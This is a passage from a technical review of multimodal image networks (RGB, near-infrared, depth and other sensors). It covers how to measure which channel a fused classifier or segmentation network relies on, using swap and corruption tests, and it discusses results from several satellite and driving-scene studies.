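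Raghavan, Rao and Selvi (2026), in *AVID*, measured this without training a detector. Their video shows distant birds and drones, most of them 8 to 16 pixels across, and the infrared camera records heat, unlike the NIR band of the satellite images. They cut out each target, converted the cut-out to greyscale and summarised it in eight numbers. They then fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the birds and another to the drones, and calculated from the overlap an upper limit on the error rate of the best possible classifier:

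error ≤ ½ × e^(−D)

Here D is the Bhattacharyya distance, which grows as the two distributions move apart. The limit falls from 0.5 when they coincide towards 0 as they separate. The table shows the limit for clean images and for five of the seven corruptions at severity 5.

| Condition | Colour | Infrared |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.148 | 0.162 |
| Speckle noise | 0.375 | 0.222 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.329 | 0.198 |
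| Uneven illumination | 0.304 | 0.245 |
| Motion blur | 0.222 | 0.215 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.186 | 0.204 |

At the same setting, speckle noise raises the limit nearly four times as much in colour (0.227) as in infrared (0.060). Gaussian blur raises it by about 0.04 in both. A network that relied equally on the two channels could therefore show a much steeper curve for colour under speckle noise, because the noise had removed more of the difference between birds and drones. These limits apply to a greyscale summary of eight numbers, and a trained network might extract more information, especially from colour. They are still good evidence that the same severity setting can remove different amounts of information from each channel.

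The number of bands can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. If noise differs between the red, green and blue bands, a network can partly average it out, because all three bands show the same shapes. NIR is a single band, so a network can't average out its noise this way. This may be why, when Godfrey and colleagues damaged everything each network received, their NIR-only segmentation network lost more performance than the others at every severity. They suggest that networks with a single band may be less robust.

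Making the damage physically realistic makes the amounts of damage even less equal across channels. Bishoff and colleagues deliberately made snow and haze weaker in NIR, as they are in reality. The results can therefore show which inputs hold up best in bad weather, but not which channel a fused network relies on more. They left their NIR-only network out of most of their analysis because its input had received less damage.

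### How to match the doses

One approach is to adjust each corruption until it changes the images by a fixed amount. A common measure of this change is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when they are identical. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) set the strength of its new corruptions so that the average SSIM at each severity matched that of the corresponding ImageNet-style corruption. RGB and NIR corruptions could be matched in the same way. But SSIM is more sensitive to some kinds of damage than others. In *RobustSpring*, Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) aimed for an SSIM of 0.7 for most corruptions and 0.2 for noise, because they judged that the images then looked about equally bad. An image can also change a lot without losing the information needed for the task, as the blurred NIR tiles showed.

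Added noise can also be compared with the noise a channel already has. Raghavan and colleagues estimate that the weakest Gaussian noise in AVID-C is 16.6 times the existing noise in colour and 7.8 times that in infrared. In the upper third of the frame, which is often plain sky, the ratios rise to about 185 and 106 because the estimates of existing noise are much lower there.

It is more direct to measure the dose by the harm it does to a network. Hendrycks and Dietterich did this to compare corruptions, since fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. For each corruption they added up a network's error rates over the five severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. A second version of the score first subtracts each network's error on clean images:

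relative corruption error = Σ(E_damaged − E_clean) / Σ(A_damaged − A_clean)

where E is the error of the network under test, A is AlexNet's error, and the sums run over the severities. This version is closer to reliance, because it measures the fall and not the final level. The two can disagree. ResNet-50, a later classifier, averaged 76.7% on the plain score and 105.0% on the relative one. It made fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged images, but its error had risen slightly more from where it began.

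Networks trained on one channel alone provide a natural way to compare how much a corruption damages each channel. Bishoff and colleagues trained such networks for land cover. Averaged over the five severities, their realistic snow lowered the RGB-only network's IoU from 0.761 to 0.46, a fall of 0.301, and the NIR-only network's from 0.757 to 0.60, a fall of 0.157. By this measure, snow damaged RGB almost twice as much as NIR. Haze damaged RGB more than three times as much, with falls of 0.291 for the RGB-only network and 0.087 for the NIR-only network.

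Suppose a fused network's IoU drops by 0.10 when snow covers only its RGB input and by 0.05 when snow covers only its NIR input (both drops are invented). The network seems to rely on RGB twice as much if we compare only these drops. Dividing each drop by the drop in the matching single-channel network gives 0.10 / 0.301 = 0.33 for RGB and 0.05 / 0.157 = 0.32 for NIR, which are nearly equal.

Dividing assumes that harm grows in proportion to the amount of corruption, which may not be true. It is safer to choose settings that do equal harm to the two single-channel networks and apply them to the fused network. Five fixed severities may not include a good match, but Shi and colleagues use a continuous scale from 0 (clean) to 1 (the worst simulated fault), which allows any setting in between.

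Single-channel networks are an imperfect way to measure the dose of damage. A network trained on NIR alone may use different features of NIR from a fused network, which can also draw on RGB. The method also fails when only the combination of channels carries the information. In the artificial data of Gat and colleagues, the answer depended on whether two numbers had the same sign, so a network given one number could only guess. No amount of damage would lower its accuracy, and the measured dose would always be zero.

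### A procedure to follow

For a trained network that takes RGB and NIR:

1. **Define the channels.** List the bands in each one, and note whether they come from one sensor or two, how well they are aligned, and what processing the images have had. Decide whether to damage them before or after that processing.

2. **Choose the corruptions.** Start with the ImageNet-C types and add faults that are typical of the sensors. Mark those that could strike one channel alone and those, like snow, that would strike both. Keep corruptions that move pixels in a separate group. For weather, prepare a realistic version for forecasting performance in the field and a dose-matched version for comparing reliance.

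3. **Set the severities.** Include the clean images as severity 0 and use at least five levels above it. Train one network on RGB alone and one on NIR alone, preferably several times each, and record how far every corruption lowers their scores on validation images. Use these falls to find matching settings.

4. **Fix the random seeds.** Save the damaged images, or the seeds that generate them, and give every network the same ones, as Shi and colleagues did. Repeat with a few different seeds. When damaging both channels, state which random choices they share. If possible, also test several networks trained from different starting points.

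5. **Run the conditions.** Test with both channels clean, RGB damaged, NIR damaged, and both damaged. Fifteen corruptions at five severities in three damaged conditions make 225 runs for each network and seed. Add the swap test for each channel.

6. **Plot the curves.** For each corruption, plot the score against severity for all three damaged conditions, and mark the clean score and the two swapped scores as horizontal lines. Draw a second plot with the fall of the matching single-channel network on the horizontal axis in place of severity. Show the spread between trained networks separately from the spread between seeds. Give an average over corruptions only alongside the separate curves, because it can hide large differences, and don't smooth out a curve that rises. In the data of Raghavan and colleagues, mild blur made birds and drones slightly easier to separate in the colour images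 before stronger blur made it harder.

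## Which channel do image classification networks rely on?

Image classifiers can reach the same accuracy while relying on different channels, and how a network combines its channels can affect which one it relies on. The main evidence comes from Godfrey and colleagues, who trained early-fusion and late-fusion networks to classify satellite images of aircraft. In the swap test, the early-fusion networks relied more on RGB and the late-fusion networks more on NIR.

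### The aircraft images

Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues (2020), in *RarePlanes*, collected 253 WorldView-3 satellite scenes of 112 places in 22 countries and had specialists label the aircraft in them. The labels include each aircraft's role, and the three civil roles differ by wingspan. Wang and Tien (2023), in *Aerial Image Object Detection With Vision Transformer Detector (ViTDet)*, list how many aircraft have each role. Godfrey and colleagues left out bombers and trainers, which had only 6 and 15 examples, leaving 14,686 aircraft in five classes.

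| Role | Aircraft | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Small civil transport | 8,002 | 54.5% |
| Medium civil transport | 5,132 | 34.9% |
| Large civil transport | 1,098 | 7.5% |
| Military transport | 283 | 1.9% |
| Military fighter | 171 | 1.2% |

The two military roles make up only 3% of the images. If a network relied on NIR to classify every military aircraft but no other images, corrupting NIR would lower its overall accuracy by at most about three points.

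Godfrey and colleagues used 74% of the images for training, 13% for validation and 13% for testing, and kept all the aircraft from one scene in the same split. Aircraft in the same scene share light, weather and season, so splitting them at random would have made the test easier. Some test scenes may still show an airport that also appears in the training set, because the dataset includes many places more than once.

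Preparing the images probably made the two channels more alike. The satellite records its colour and NIR bands at 1.24 to 1.56 metres per pixel, and a separate black-and-white image at 0.31 to 0.39 metres. Godfrey and colleagues used the black-and-white image to sharpen the other bands by the Brovey method, which multiplies every band of a pixel by the same factor. Much of the fine detail in RGB and NIR, including the outlines that show wingspan and wing shape, therefore comes from the same black-and-white image.

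This may help explain why the RGB-only and NIR-only networks did equally well. All the designs scored within one point of each other, and with about 1,900 test images, chance alone can move an accuracy of 92% by about 0.6 points either way. When either channel is enough to classify the images, the training data do little to favor one over the other, so details of a network's design or training can determine which one it relies on.

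### The four designs

All four designs start from ResNet34, a 34-layer image network pretrained on ImageNet. Two take a single channel, either RGB or NIR. The early-fusion design takes all four bands together and changes only the first layer of ResNet34, apart from the final layer, which every design must replace for the new classes. The late-fusion design has one ResNet34 for RGB and another for NIR. Each produces 512 features, and a small final network with two hidden layers of 512 units joins them.

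Godfrey and colleagues trained five networks of each fusion design for 100 passes through the training images. The five started from the same ImageNet weights but differed in the random starting weights of their new layers and in the order of the training examples. The spread between them therefore doesn't show how much the result depends on the ImageNet weights.

### What the two tests found

| Test | Early fusion | Late fusion |
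|---|---|---|
| Swapping one channel | larger fall for RGB | slightly larger fall for NIR |
| Damaging one channel | slightly larger fall for RGB, with overlapping confidence intervals | about the same fall for either |

Godfrey and colleagues published these results as charts without printed values. In the text, they describe late-fusion networks as far more reliant on NIR than early-fusion networks are, but say the late-fusion networks rely only slightly more on NIR than on RGB.

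A swap score of around 50% on this dataset would mean almost complete reliance on one channel. A randomly chosen donor has the same role as the original aircraft 42.5% of the time, which is the sum of the squared class shares. A network that uses only NIR, has an accuracy of 92%, and predicts each role about as often as it occurs would therefore still be right about 42.5% of the time after a swap. Its accuracy would fall by 49.5 points, so its model-normalised score would be 49.5 / 92, or 54%.

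For the corruption test, Godfrey and colleagues averaged accuracy over all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at each severity. Corruptions of equal severity may not harm RGB and NIR equally. But when Godfrey and colleagues corrupted each network's entire input, all four designs, including the single-channel networks, lost a similar amount of accuracy. This means the corruptions did roughly equal harm to RGB and NIR on average. The late-fusion networks also lost equal accuracy when either channel was corrupted alone, which suggests they rely about equally on both.

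The early-fusion result is harder to judge. Overlapping confidence intervals don't rule out a real difference, especially since the same five networks were tested in both conditions. Subtracting one fall from the other within each network would be a more sensitive test. If RGB damage did more harm in all five, chance alone would produce a unanimous result in either direction only once in 16 times.

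Fusion design had little effect on how well these classifiers withstood damage to both channels. *On the Benefits of Early Fusion in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2020) had earlier found an advantage for early fusion with sound and images. On noisy inputs, a model that joined the channels in its first layer always did at least as well as one that joined them in a late, fully connected layer.

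### The explanation by share of features

Godfrey and colleagues offer a simple explanation, which they call heuristic. RGB makes up three of the four input bands in both designs. In late fusion, however, each branch passes 512 features to the final layers, so RGB and NIR each supply half of those layers' input.

A simplified calculation shows how the number of features could affect reliance. Suppose that m RGB features and n NIR features all carry the same signal at the same strength. The final layer adds them up, with weights that start at zero. Training repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to its feature's effect on the error, so identical features get identical weights. The share of the total that comes from NIR is then

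NIR share = n / (m + n)

This gives NIR 25% in early fusion, where it is one of four input bands, and 50% in late fusion, where each branch contributes 512 features.

This explains why reliance shifted towards NIR, but not why the network relies on NIR more than on the other channel. The damage test results are more consistent with equal reliance on both channels than the swap test results are. This difference between the tests may mean little, because swap scores need not be proportional to the weights. When the two branches give conflicting answers with equal confidence, the branch with slightly more weight determines the output every time, so a small difference in weight can produce a large difference in swap scores.

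The explanation also makes predictions for other branch widths. A NIR branch with 128 features, next to an RGB branch with 512, would supply 20% of the combined features. Widening the RGB branch to 1,536 features would reduce the share of a 512-feature NIR branch to 25%, and late fusion should then behave like early fusion. A cleaner test would pass three copies of the 512 NIR features to the final layers. NIR would then make up 75% of the features without adding any information, so a rise in NIR reliance would support the explanation. Godfrey and colleagues did not test other widths, and they note that their segmentation results are in tension with the explanation.

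Even in the simplified calculation, the number of features is not all that matters. If the NIR features are c times as large as the RGB features, training changes their weights c times as fast, and each weight then multiplies a feature c times as large. The share becomes

NIR share = nc² / (m + nc²)

With 512 features on each side, NIR features that are 20% larger would have a 59% share, and NIR features twice as large would have an 80% share.

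The calculation also assumes that the channels are fully redundant. When they aren't, a channel's importance can far exceed its share of the input. *Enhancing coastal water body segmentation with Landsat Irish Coastal Segmentation (LICS) dataset* (2024) tested a network that finds water in stacked satellite bands. Permuting the NIR band lowered accuracy by 38.96 percentage points, while permuting the blue band lowered it by 0.15 and the green band by 0.12, even though all three bands have the same share of the input.

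### What else could produce the pattern

Besides the number of features, the two designs differ in how many weights are used only for NIR. In early fusion, these weights are all in the first layer. A standard ResNet34 has 64 filters there, each covering 7 × 7 pixels, so NIR has 3,136 weights of its own and shares the later layers with RGB. In late fusion, NIR has its own network of about 21 million weights. That network can learn features suited to NIR at every stage, which could increase reliance on NIR regardless of the number of final features.

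Early fusion also makes it easier to compare bands. *Progressive Fusion for Multimodal Integration* (2022) shows that, for a simple linear network, late fusion equals early fusion with all the cross-channel terms set to zero. Godfrey and colleagues' late-fusion classifiers are not linear, and their final layers can combine the channels, but only after each branch has condensed its input.

After a swap, an early-fusion network processes two overlaid aircraft from the first layer onwards. Three of the four bands show the RGB aircraft, so its outline may dominate. A late-fusion network instead processes the two aircraft separately, and its final layers receive two sets of features that may indicate different roles.

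The starting weights are another possible cause. ImageNet has no NIR band, so Godfrey and colleagues copied the first-layer weights for red to NIR. Some filters in a colour network respond to the difference between red and green, for example with weights of +1 for red, −1 for green and 0 for blue. An edge equally strong in every band has no effect on such a filter, because red and green cancel out. If NIR is added with a weight of +1, the filter responds to that edge through NIR alone. Copying the red weights can therefore give NIR more influence in early fusion than its one band in four would suggest.

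In late fusion, copying the red weights would seem to favour RGB, because the RGB branch starts with weights that fit its input, while the NIR branch starts with filters from a colour network but receives only one band. The copying therefore does not obviously explain NIR's lead, though its effect after 100 passes of training is hard to predict. Training more networks, either with NIR weights copied from green or with all weights initially random, would show how much the initial weights matter.

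Godfrey and colleagues also scaled the two channels differently, standardising NIR with the mean and standard deviation of the aircraft images but RGB with those of ImageNet. The RGB signal will be weaker than the NIR signal if the aircraft images have less contrast than ImageNet photographs, and stronger if they have more. This probably matters more for early fusion, where the first layer mixes the bands before the ResNet rescales its signals. When each channel has its own branch, that rescaling largely removes differences in contrast.

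One could separate the effect of NIR's content from the effect of the design by replacing NIR with a copy of the red band and retraining both designs. The extra channel would then add no information. If the late-fusion networks still relied slightly more on the single-band branch, the properties of near-infrared light could not be the reason.

### Which branch learns first

Late fusion may also favour whichever branch learns faster. Once one branch classifies most training examples correctly, little error remains to train the other. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) analyses this effect in simplified networks without nonlinear steps. The later such a network joins its channels, the longer it learns from one channel alone.

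Experiments with image networks have found similar imbalances. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) tested late fusion with two ResNet-18 branches on an artificial two-channel version of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. When one channel was much more informative, the networks underused the channel that was slower to learn, typically the more informative one, even though the branches had the same architecture and number of features. These networks did worse than a network trained on the better channel alone. When the channels were nearly equal, as they are in the aircraft data, late fusion did slightly better than the better single-channel network.

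*Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that in three existing models for detecting anomalies in colour and depth images, one channel suppressed the other, even though a model trained on the suppressed channel alone did well. Interfering with learning early in training did lasting harm. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) instead attributes the loss of a channel to the layers that combine the channels, where a single unit can mix features from both.

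Learning speed could explain the aircraft results only if the NIR branch learns slightly faster than the RGB branch. One could test this by starting to train the NIR branch a few passes late and measuring whether the network then relies more on RGB.

### Later studies of classifiers

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison on RarePlanes. The companion study by Bishoff and colleagues covers only segmentation. The closest later work on classification is *On What Depends the Robustness of Multi-source Models to Missing Data* (Mena, Arenas and colleagues, 2025), which removed whole data sources from trained networks.

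One of their datasets, CropHarvest, has four sources: optical satellite images with 11 bands, and radar, weather and topography with two bands each. The networks classified each place either as cropland or not, or as one of ten crop types. Two of the designs, ISensD and OOD-f, roughly correspond to early and late fusion. ISensD joins the sources at the input, while OOD-f gives each source its own branch with 128 features and combines the results. The table shows the fall in weighted F1, a score out of 100 that counts both missed and false detections, averaged over five runs.

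| Source removed | Cropland, ISensD | Cropland, OOD-f | Crop type, ISensD | Crop type, OOD-f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | 7.4 | 2.2 | 25.2 | 8.0 |
| Radar | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Weather | −0.4 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Topography | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The results partly agree with those of Godfrey and colleagues. The optical images have by far the most bands, and removing them did much less harm when each source had its own branch. On the cropland task, the most important source even changed from optical to weather.

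But the number of features doesn't determine how much a network relies on a source. Every source in OOD-f has 128 features, yet on crop types the falls range from 0.1 to 8.0 points. The order of the sources also depends on the task, with weather mattering most for cropland and optical images for crop types. Mena and colleagues suggest that climate helps show whether crops will grow in a place, but not which crop is growing there.

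This is weaker evidence about fusion than the aircraft experiment, because the designs also differ in their training. ISensD was trained with randomly chosen sources set to zero, OOD-f was trained with every combination of missing sources, and each used its own optimiser settings. Training with missing sources can itself reduce the fall in performance. *Increasing the Robustness of Model Predictions to Missing Sensors in Earth Observation*, which introduced ISensD, leaves open whether such a network withstands a missing sensor because it adapts, it ignores that sensor, or the sensor's data are irrelevant to the task.

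Designs can still differ greatly in how much their performance drops when a source is removed. Mena and colleagues also trained networks to identify tree species from optical and radar satellite images and a detailed aerial photograph. Removing the photograph lowered the F1 score of OOD-f from 68.0 to 27.1. Two other designs, which use attention to adjust the weight of each source, lost only 4.3 and 6.3 points.

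## Do segmentation networks rely on different channels from classification networks?

When Godfrey and colleagues repeated their tests on segmentation networks, both fusion designs relied more on RGB than on NIR, especially late fusion. In their aircraft classifiers, late fusion had instead shifted reliance towards NIR. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that segmentation and classification networks may use the channels in quite different ways. But the two experiments differed in much more than the task, and they trained only one segmentation network of each design. Other studies suggest that the images, the labels and the network's design can each change which channel matters most.

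### The land-cover experiment

Urban Semantic 3D (US3D) is a collection of satellite images of Atlanta, Jacksonville and Omaha with a land-cover label for every pixel. Godfrey and colleagues cut the images into 27,021 tiles of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, each roughly 300 to 700 metres across. They used 21,776 tiles for training, 2,102 for validation and 3,142 for testing, and kept all tiles from one satellite image in the same split. They balanced the locations across the splits, so the test does not measure how well the networks would perform in a new city.

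The segmentation networks use DeepLabv3, in which a backbone turns the image into a coarse grid of features and a head turns the grid into a label for each pixel. The head uses atrous convolutions, whose filters have gaps between their weights, so each filter covers a wide area with few weights. The backbone is ResNet50, a 50-layer relative of the ResNet34 in the aircraft classifiers. In late fusion, RGB and NIR each have their own ResNet50, which produces 2,048 features at every grid position, so the head receives 4,096 features per position.

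All four designs reached a validation IoU between 0.53 and 0.55, so a second channel added little to the score.

In the swap test, both fused networks lost more performance when RGB came from another tile than when NIR did, and the difference was larger for late fusion. The corruption test also showed more reliance on RGB. Damaging RGB alone lowered IoU almost as much as damaging both channels, and the two losses would be equal if a network ignored NIR completely. Damaging NIR alone did much less harm, especially in the late-fusion network.

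The same pattern could appear if the corruptions damaged NIR less than RGB, but that is unlikely, because the NIR-only network's performance dropped the most of the four when the whole input was corrupted. By this measure, the corruptions harmed NIR at least as much as RGB, yet the fused networks' performance hardly dropped when only NIR was corrupted.

When every input was corrupted, the early-fusion network was the most robust, followed by late fusion, RGB alone and NIR alone. The late-fusion network did worse than the early-fusion one despite having far more weights, which is evidence against an explanation Godfrey and colleagues consider, that networks with more inputs, and so more weights, are more robust. They also note that the ranking nearly matches the one on clean test images, where the two fused networks tied for first. Networks that do better on clean images often do better on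 corrupted ones.

### Why the share of features does not explain it

Godfrey and colleagues attributed the aircraft results to NIR's share of the features. That share is the same in the segmentation networks, one band in four at the input and half of the features at the head, so late fusion should again have increased reliance on NIR, but reliance decreased.

The explanation could still work if it included the size of the features, which also affected the NIR share in the simplified calculation for the aircraft classifiers. With equal numbers of features, NIR features one third as large as the RGB features would have a share of only 10%. But a suitable difference in size could produce any result, so the number of features alone would no longer predict anything. Finding out whether the sizes differ in this way would require measuring the features in both sets of networks.

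The conflict could also be due to chance in training, since equally accurate networks can differ in how much they rely on each channel. Godfrey and colleagues trained only one network per design, so we can't tell how much a second late-fusion network's reliance would differ from the first's. They cite the cost of training and leave a larger experiment to future work.

### A score that rose with the damage

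The segmentation score rose as elastic distortion, one of the 15 corruptions, became more severe, even though the labels stayed fixed. Godfrey and colleagues call this result bizarre.

Elastic distortion moves pixels within small areas and then blurs the image, but the labels stay in place, so a network that correctly labels a displaced roof scores lower. Godfrey and colleagues explain that moving the labels would have required blurring them too, giving each pixel a probability for every class, but their software stored only one class per pixel.

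Fixed labels explain why the scores might be too low, but they would explain a rise only if the mismatch shrank as severity increased. The severity number does not have to track how far pixels move, so this could happen if the lower settings shift large areas of the image a long way and the higher settings only jumble pixels locally. Measuring the average displacement at each setting would test this. Godfrey and colleagues call a repeat with more careful labels a high priority.

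The anomaly makes the averaged curves a little flatter, but its effect on the main result is limited because elastic distortion is only one of the 15 corruptions averaged.

### Snow and haze over the same cities

The companion study by Bishoff and colleagues used the same tiles and four designs. It trained the networks with a different learning rate and for 150 to 180 passes through the data instead of 400, so these appear to be separate networks. The study added simulated snow or haze to both channels at once, with weaker effects in NIR, as in reality. The table gives its reported mean IoU scores, averaged over five severities for snow and haze.

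| Network | Clean | Snow | Haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIR only | 0.757 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| RGB only | 0.761 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Early fusion | 0.769 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Late fusion | 0.764 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The four networks perform almost equally well on clean images. Bishoff and colleagues trained the RGB design five times and found a standard deviation of 0.002. Early fusion's lead of 0.005 over late fusion is therefore small but may be real, while the gap of 0.003 between late fusion and RGB alone could easily be due to chance.

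These scores are much higher than the 0.53 to 0.55 in the first study, although the images and designs are the same. The way of averaging probably accounts for much of the difference. Bishoff and colleagues pooled all pixels before computing IoU, so their figure is not the average over classes that "mean IoU" usually refers to. In a pooled score, every wrong pixel adds to the combined area twice, once for the class the network chose and once for the true class. If a is the share of pixels that the network gets right, the pooled score is

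IoU = a / (2 − a)

The RGB-only network classified 86.5% of pixels correctly, and 0.865 / 1.135 is 0.762, which matches the published 0.761 apart from rounding. An ordinary average over its five land-cover classes would be 0.818. The pooled score is therefore pixel accuracy on another scale, and rare classes hardly affect it. The formula in the first study averages the IoU of separate tiles. This can give a much lower score, because marking even one pixel as water in a tile without water can give an IoU of zero for that class.

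The weather results support the finding that early fusion relies more on NIR than late fusion does. NIR was damaged less, so a network that relies more on it should lose less. Early fusion lost 0.119 in snow and 0.159 in haze, while late fusion lost 0.264 and 0.234. Bishoff and colleagues also make this connection. The networks were probably trained separately, so their result is a partial replication, but it comes from a different test, and the study reports repeated training only for the RGB design.

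Training-data poisoning, in which an attacker plants altered images in the training set, had similar success rates against all four designs, from 89% to 94%.

### What it means that NIR alone did best in haze

The NIR-only network scored 0.67 in haze, better than early fusion at 0.61 and late fusion at 0.53. The simulation put less haze into the NIR image, so this result doesn't show that NIR-only networks are more robust in general.

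The comparison is still informative about the fused networks, which received the same lightly damaged NIR image as the NIR-only network, plus a badly damaged RGB image. A fused network that ignored RGB and used NIR as well as the NIR-only network did would have scored 0.67. Late fusion scored 0.14 less in haze. Its score was much closer to the RGB-only network's 0.47, as one would expect if it relied mainly on RGB.

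The hazy RGB image may not account for all of the 0.14. A network trained on both channels may never learn to use NIR as well as one trained on NIR alone. The fused networks also trained on clean images, where the two channels are about equally good, so training didn't push them to rely less on RGB in haze.

The scores for separate classes make the failure clearer. These are the IoU values in haze:

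| Network | Ground | Foliage | Building | Water | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIR only | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| RGB only | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Early fusion | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Late fusion | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Late fusion did worse than either single-channel network on buildings, water and roads, and also in snow. Heavy reliance on RGB could lower its scores to the level of RGB alone, but not below it. The head may perform poorly when one branch gives faint features and the other gives clear ones, because that combination never occurred in training. The pooled score largely hides these low scores because ground and foliage probably cover most of the pixels.

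Early fusion also scored only 0.25 on water in haze, but in snow it scored 0.75, better than both single-channel networks. Such a large difference between two kinds of weather suggests that one network's scores on a rare class such as water are weak evidence.

The foliage results fit the physics better, since plants are bright in NIR. In snow, early fusion scored 0.63 on foliage, the same as NIR alone, while RGB alone scored 0.27 and late fusion scored 0.44.

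### What changed along with the task

The aircraft and land-cover experiments differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Aircraft classification | Land-cover segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Images | crops around one aircraft | large tiles from three cities |
| Backbone | ResNet34 | ResNet50 |
| Pretraining | ImageNet, for classification | COCO, for segmentation |
| Loss | cross-entropy | Dice |
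| Optimiser and passes | stochastic gradient descent, 100 | Adam, 400 |
| Late-fusion head | two hidden layers on 1,024 features | atrous convolutions on 4,096 features per position |
| Scaling of NIR | statistics of the aircraft images | statistics of ImageNet's red band |
| Score | accuracy | IoU |
| Networks per fusion design | five | one |

Cross-entropy penalises a network for giving the right answer a low probability. Dice loss measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions, much as IoU does, so it can give small regions more influence on training than cross-entropy does. If one channel is more useful for segmenting small regions, the choice of loss could change how much the network relies on that channel, even with the same images and labels.

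The images and labels may matter most. An aircraft's role depends on its size and shape, which the sharpened images show about equally well in both channels. Land cover depends more on material, which NIR might help more to identify, so it is surprising that the segmentation networks relied on NIR less. But this isn't evidence that the task caused the difference.

The channel a network relies on most can change with the labels, even when the task is still classification. In the CropHarvest experiments of Mena and colleagues, the source that mattered most to one design differed between two classification tasks with the same inputs. A difference in reliance between aircraft roles and land cover could therefore come from the labels alone.

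### Swapped tiles no longer line up

The swap test also means something different when every pixel has a label. An aircraft classifier averages its features over the whole image before choosing a role, so it matters little if the NIR aircraft is a few pixels away from the RGB one. The donor aircraft also often has the right role. In land-cover segmentation, the RGB and NIR images have to match at each position. Suppose trees cover a quarter of each of two tiles, but in unrelated places. If we pair the RGB image of one tile with the NIR image of the other, only a quarter of the tree pixels in RGB will coincide with trees in NIR.

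In segmentation, the swap therefore brings in the wrong content and also puts edges in the wrong places. Both can raise the perceptual score, so a segmentation network with a higher NIR score than a classifier does not necessarily rely more on what NIR shows about materials.

Misalignment alone can't explain why RGB scored higher than NIR within the same network. When the network receives the RGB image of tile A and the NIR image of tile B, one compares its output with tile A's labels to score NIR and with tile B's labels to score RGB. The mismatched pair is the same in both cases, so over many random swaps, the two scores differ only because the output agrees more often with the labels of the tile that supplied one of the channels. In US3D, that channel was RGB.

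The corruption test also found greater reliance on RGB, which gives further support because most of its 15 corruptions do not shift the image. One could measure the effect of alignment directly by shifting a tile's own NIR image by a few pixels and seeing how much of the fall in performance remains.

### Driving scenes with four sensors

Segmentation networks do not always rely most on RGB. Liao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures*, tested five networks on DELIVER, a set of simulated driving scenes with 25 classes. Each scene has an RGB image, a depth map, LiDAR points and the output of an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. The researchers trained the networks with all four sensors, then set the input from one or more sensors to zero at test time without retraining. The table shows the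 mean IoU (out of 100) with all four sensors and how many points it drops when one is removed.

| Network | All four | RGB lost | Depth lost | Event camera lost | LiDAR lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNeXt | 66.33 | 15.35 | 43.41 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| GeminiFusion | 66.92 | 12.06 | 50.74 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| MAGIC | 66.10 | 7.66 | 23.30 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| MAGIC++ | 67.34 | 9.03 | 26.17 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
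| StitchFusion | 68.20 | 12.49 | 34.54 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

All five networks depended more on depth than on RGB. This includes CMNeXt, which treats RGB as the main input and the other sensors as supplements. Its performance fell nearly three times as much without depth as without RGB. Liao and colleagues stress that CMNeXt relies too much on RGB, and removing RGB did hurt it more than the other four networks.

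Part of the large fall for depth may come from the zeros themselves, not just the lost information. Liao and colleagues also set only a random part of a sensor's data to zero. Removing a quarter of the depth data this way lowered every network's score more than removing the whole RGB image. MAGIC fell from 66.10 to 43.96 with a quarter of the depth data missing, and only slightly further, to 42.80, with all of it missing. If lost information were the only problem, the remaining three quarters of the depth map should still have been useful. The zeros may act as scattered false depths that distort the network's predictions for the whole scene.

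Removing the event camera or LiDAR had almost no effect, and Liao and colleagues conclude that the two sensors are relatively redundant. They weren't just backing each other up, because RGB and depth alone scored within 0.02 points of all four sensors in every network. The networks may have found the same information in RGB and depth, or may have learned to ignore the other two sensors. StitchFusion scored 30.93 with only RGB and 33.55 with RGB and LiDAR, which suggests that it had not learned to ignore LiDAR and could use it when depth was missing.

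A separate noise test is less useful for comparing channels because Liao and colleagues added noise to all the sensors at once. They blame over-reliance on RGB for CMNeXt's drop from 35.23 under light noise to 2.31 under heavy noise, but the test can't isolate RGB's effect.

### Removing bands from satellite foundation models

Two recent studies removed bands in both classification and segmentation tasks. They used foundation models, which are large networks trained on many unlabelled or general images and then adapted to particular tasks. Both studies also did some retraining after removing the bands, so their results don't purely measure how much the original networks relied on those bands.

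Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) assembled 19 datasets in *GEO-Bench-2* to compare such models. In one experiment they gave the models only RGB and fine-tuned the whole network again for each dataset, so the result shows how much the extra bands help a network that can adapt to their absence.

Eight datasets showed a statistically significant fall. Two were for classifying land cover and climate zones. The other six required a prediction for every pixel: crop types, field boundaries, clouds, buildings, forest biomass and burn scars. The extra bands can therefore matter in both kinds of task. The fall was by far the largest for burn scars, possibly because some scars are not visible in ordinary colour.

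This dataset would suit a swap test better than US3D. Godfrey and colleagues list as a limitation that networks can do both of their tasks with RGB alone, so the networks have little need for NIR. On burn scars, a network that performs well with all bands is more likely to depend on something outside RGB.

Simumba and colleagues also compared optical images alone with optical images plus radar. Adding radar improved estimates of forest biomass, made crop mapping worse for every model tested, and had mixed effects on land-cover classification.

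Dias, Potnis and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Flexible Designs for Geospatial Multimodal Foundation Models*, retrained less of the network. They pretrained three designs on the same images, froze the backbones, and trained only a new final part for each set of bands. The backbones could not adapt to the missing bands, but the new final part could learn to use the remaining features as well as possible.

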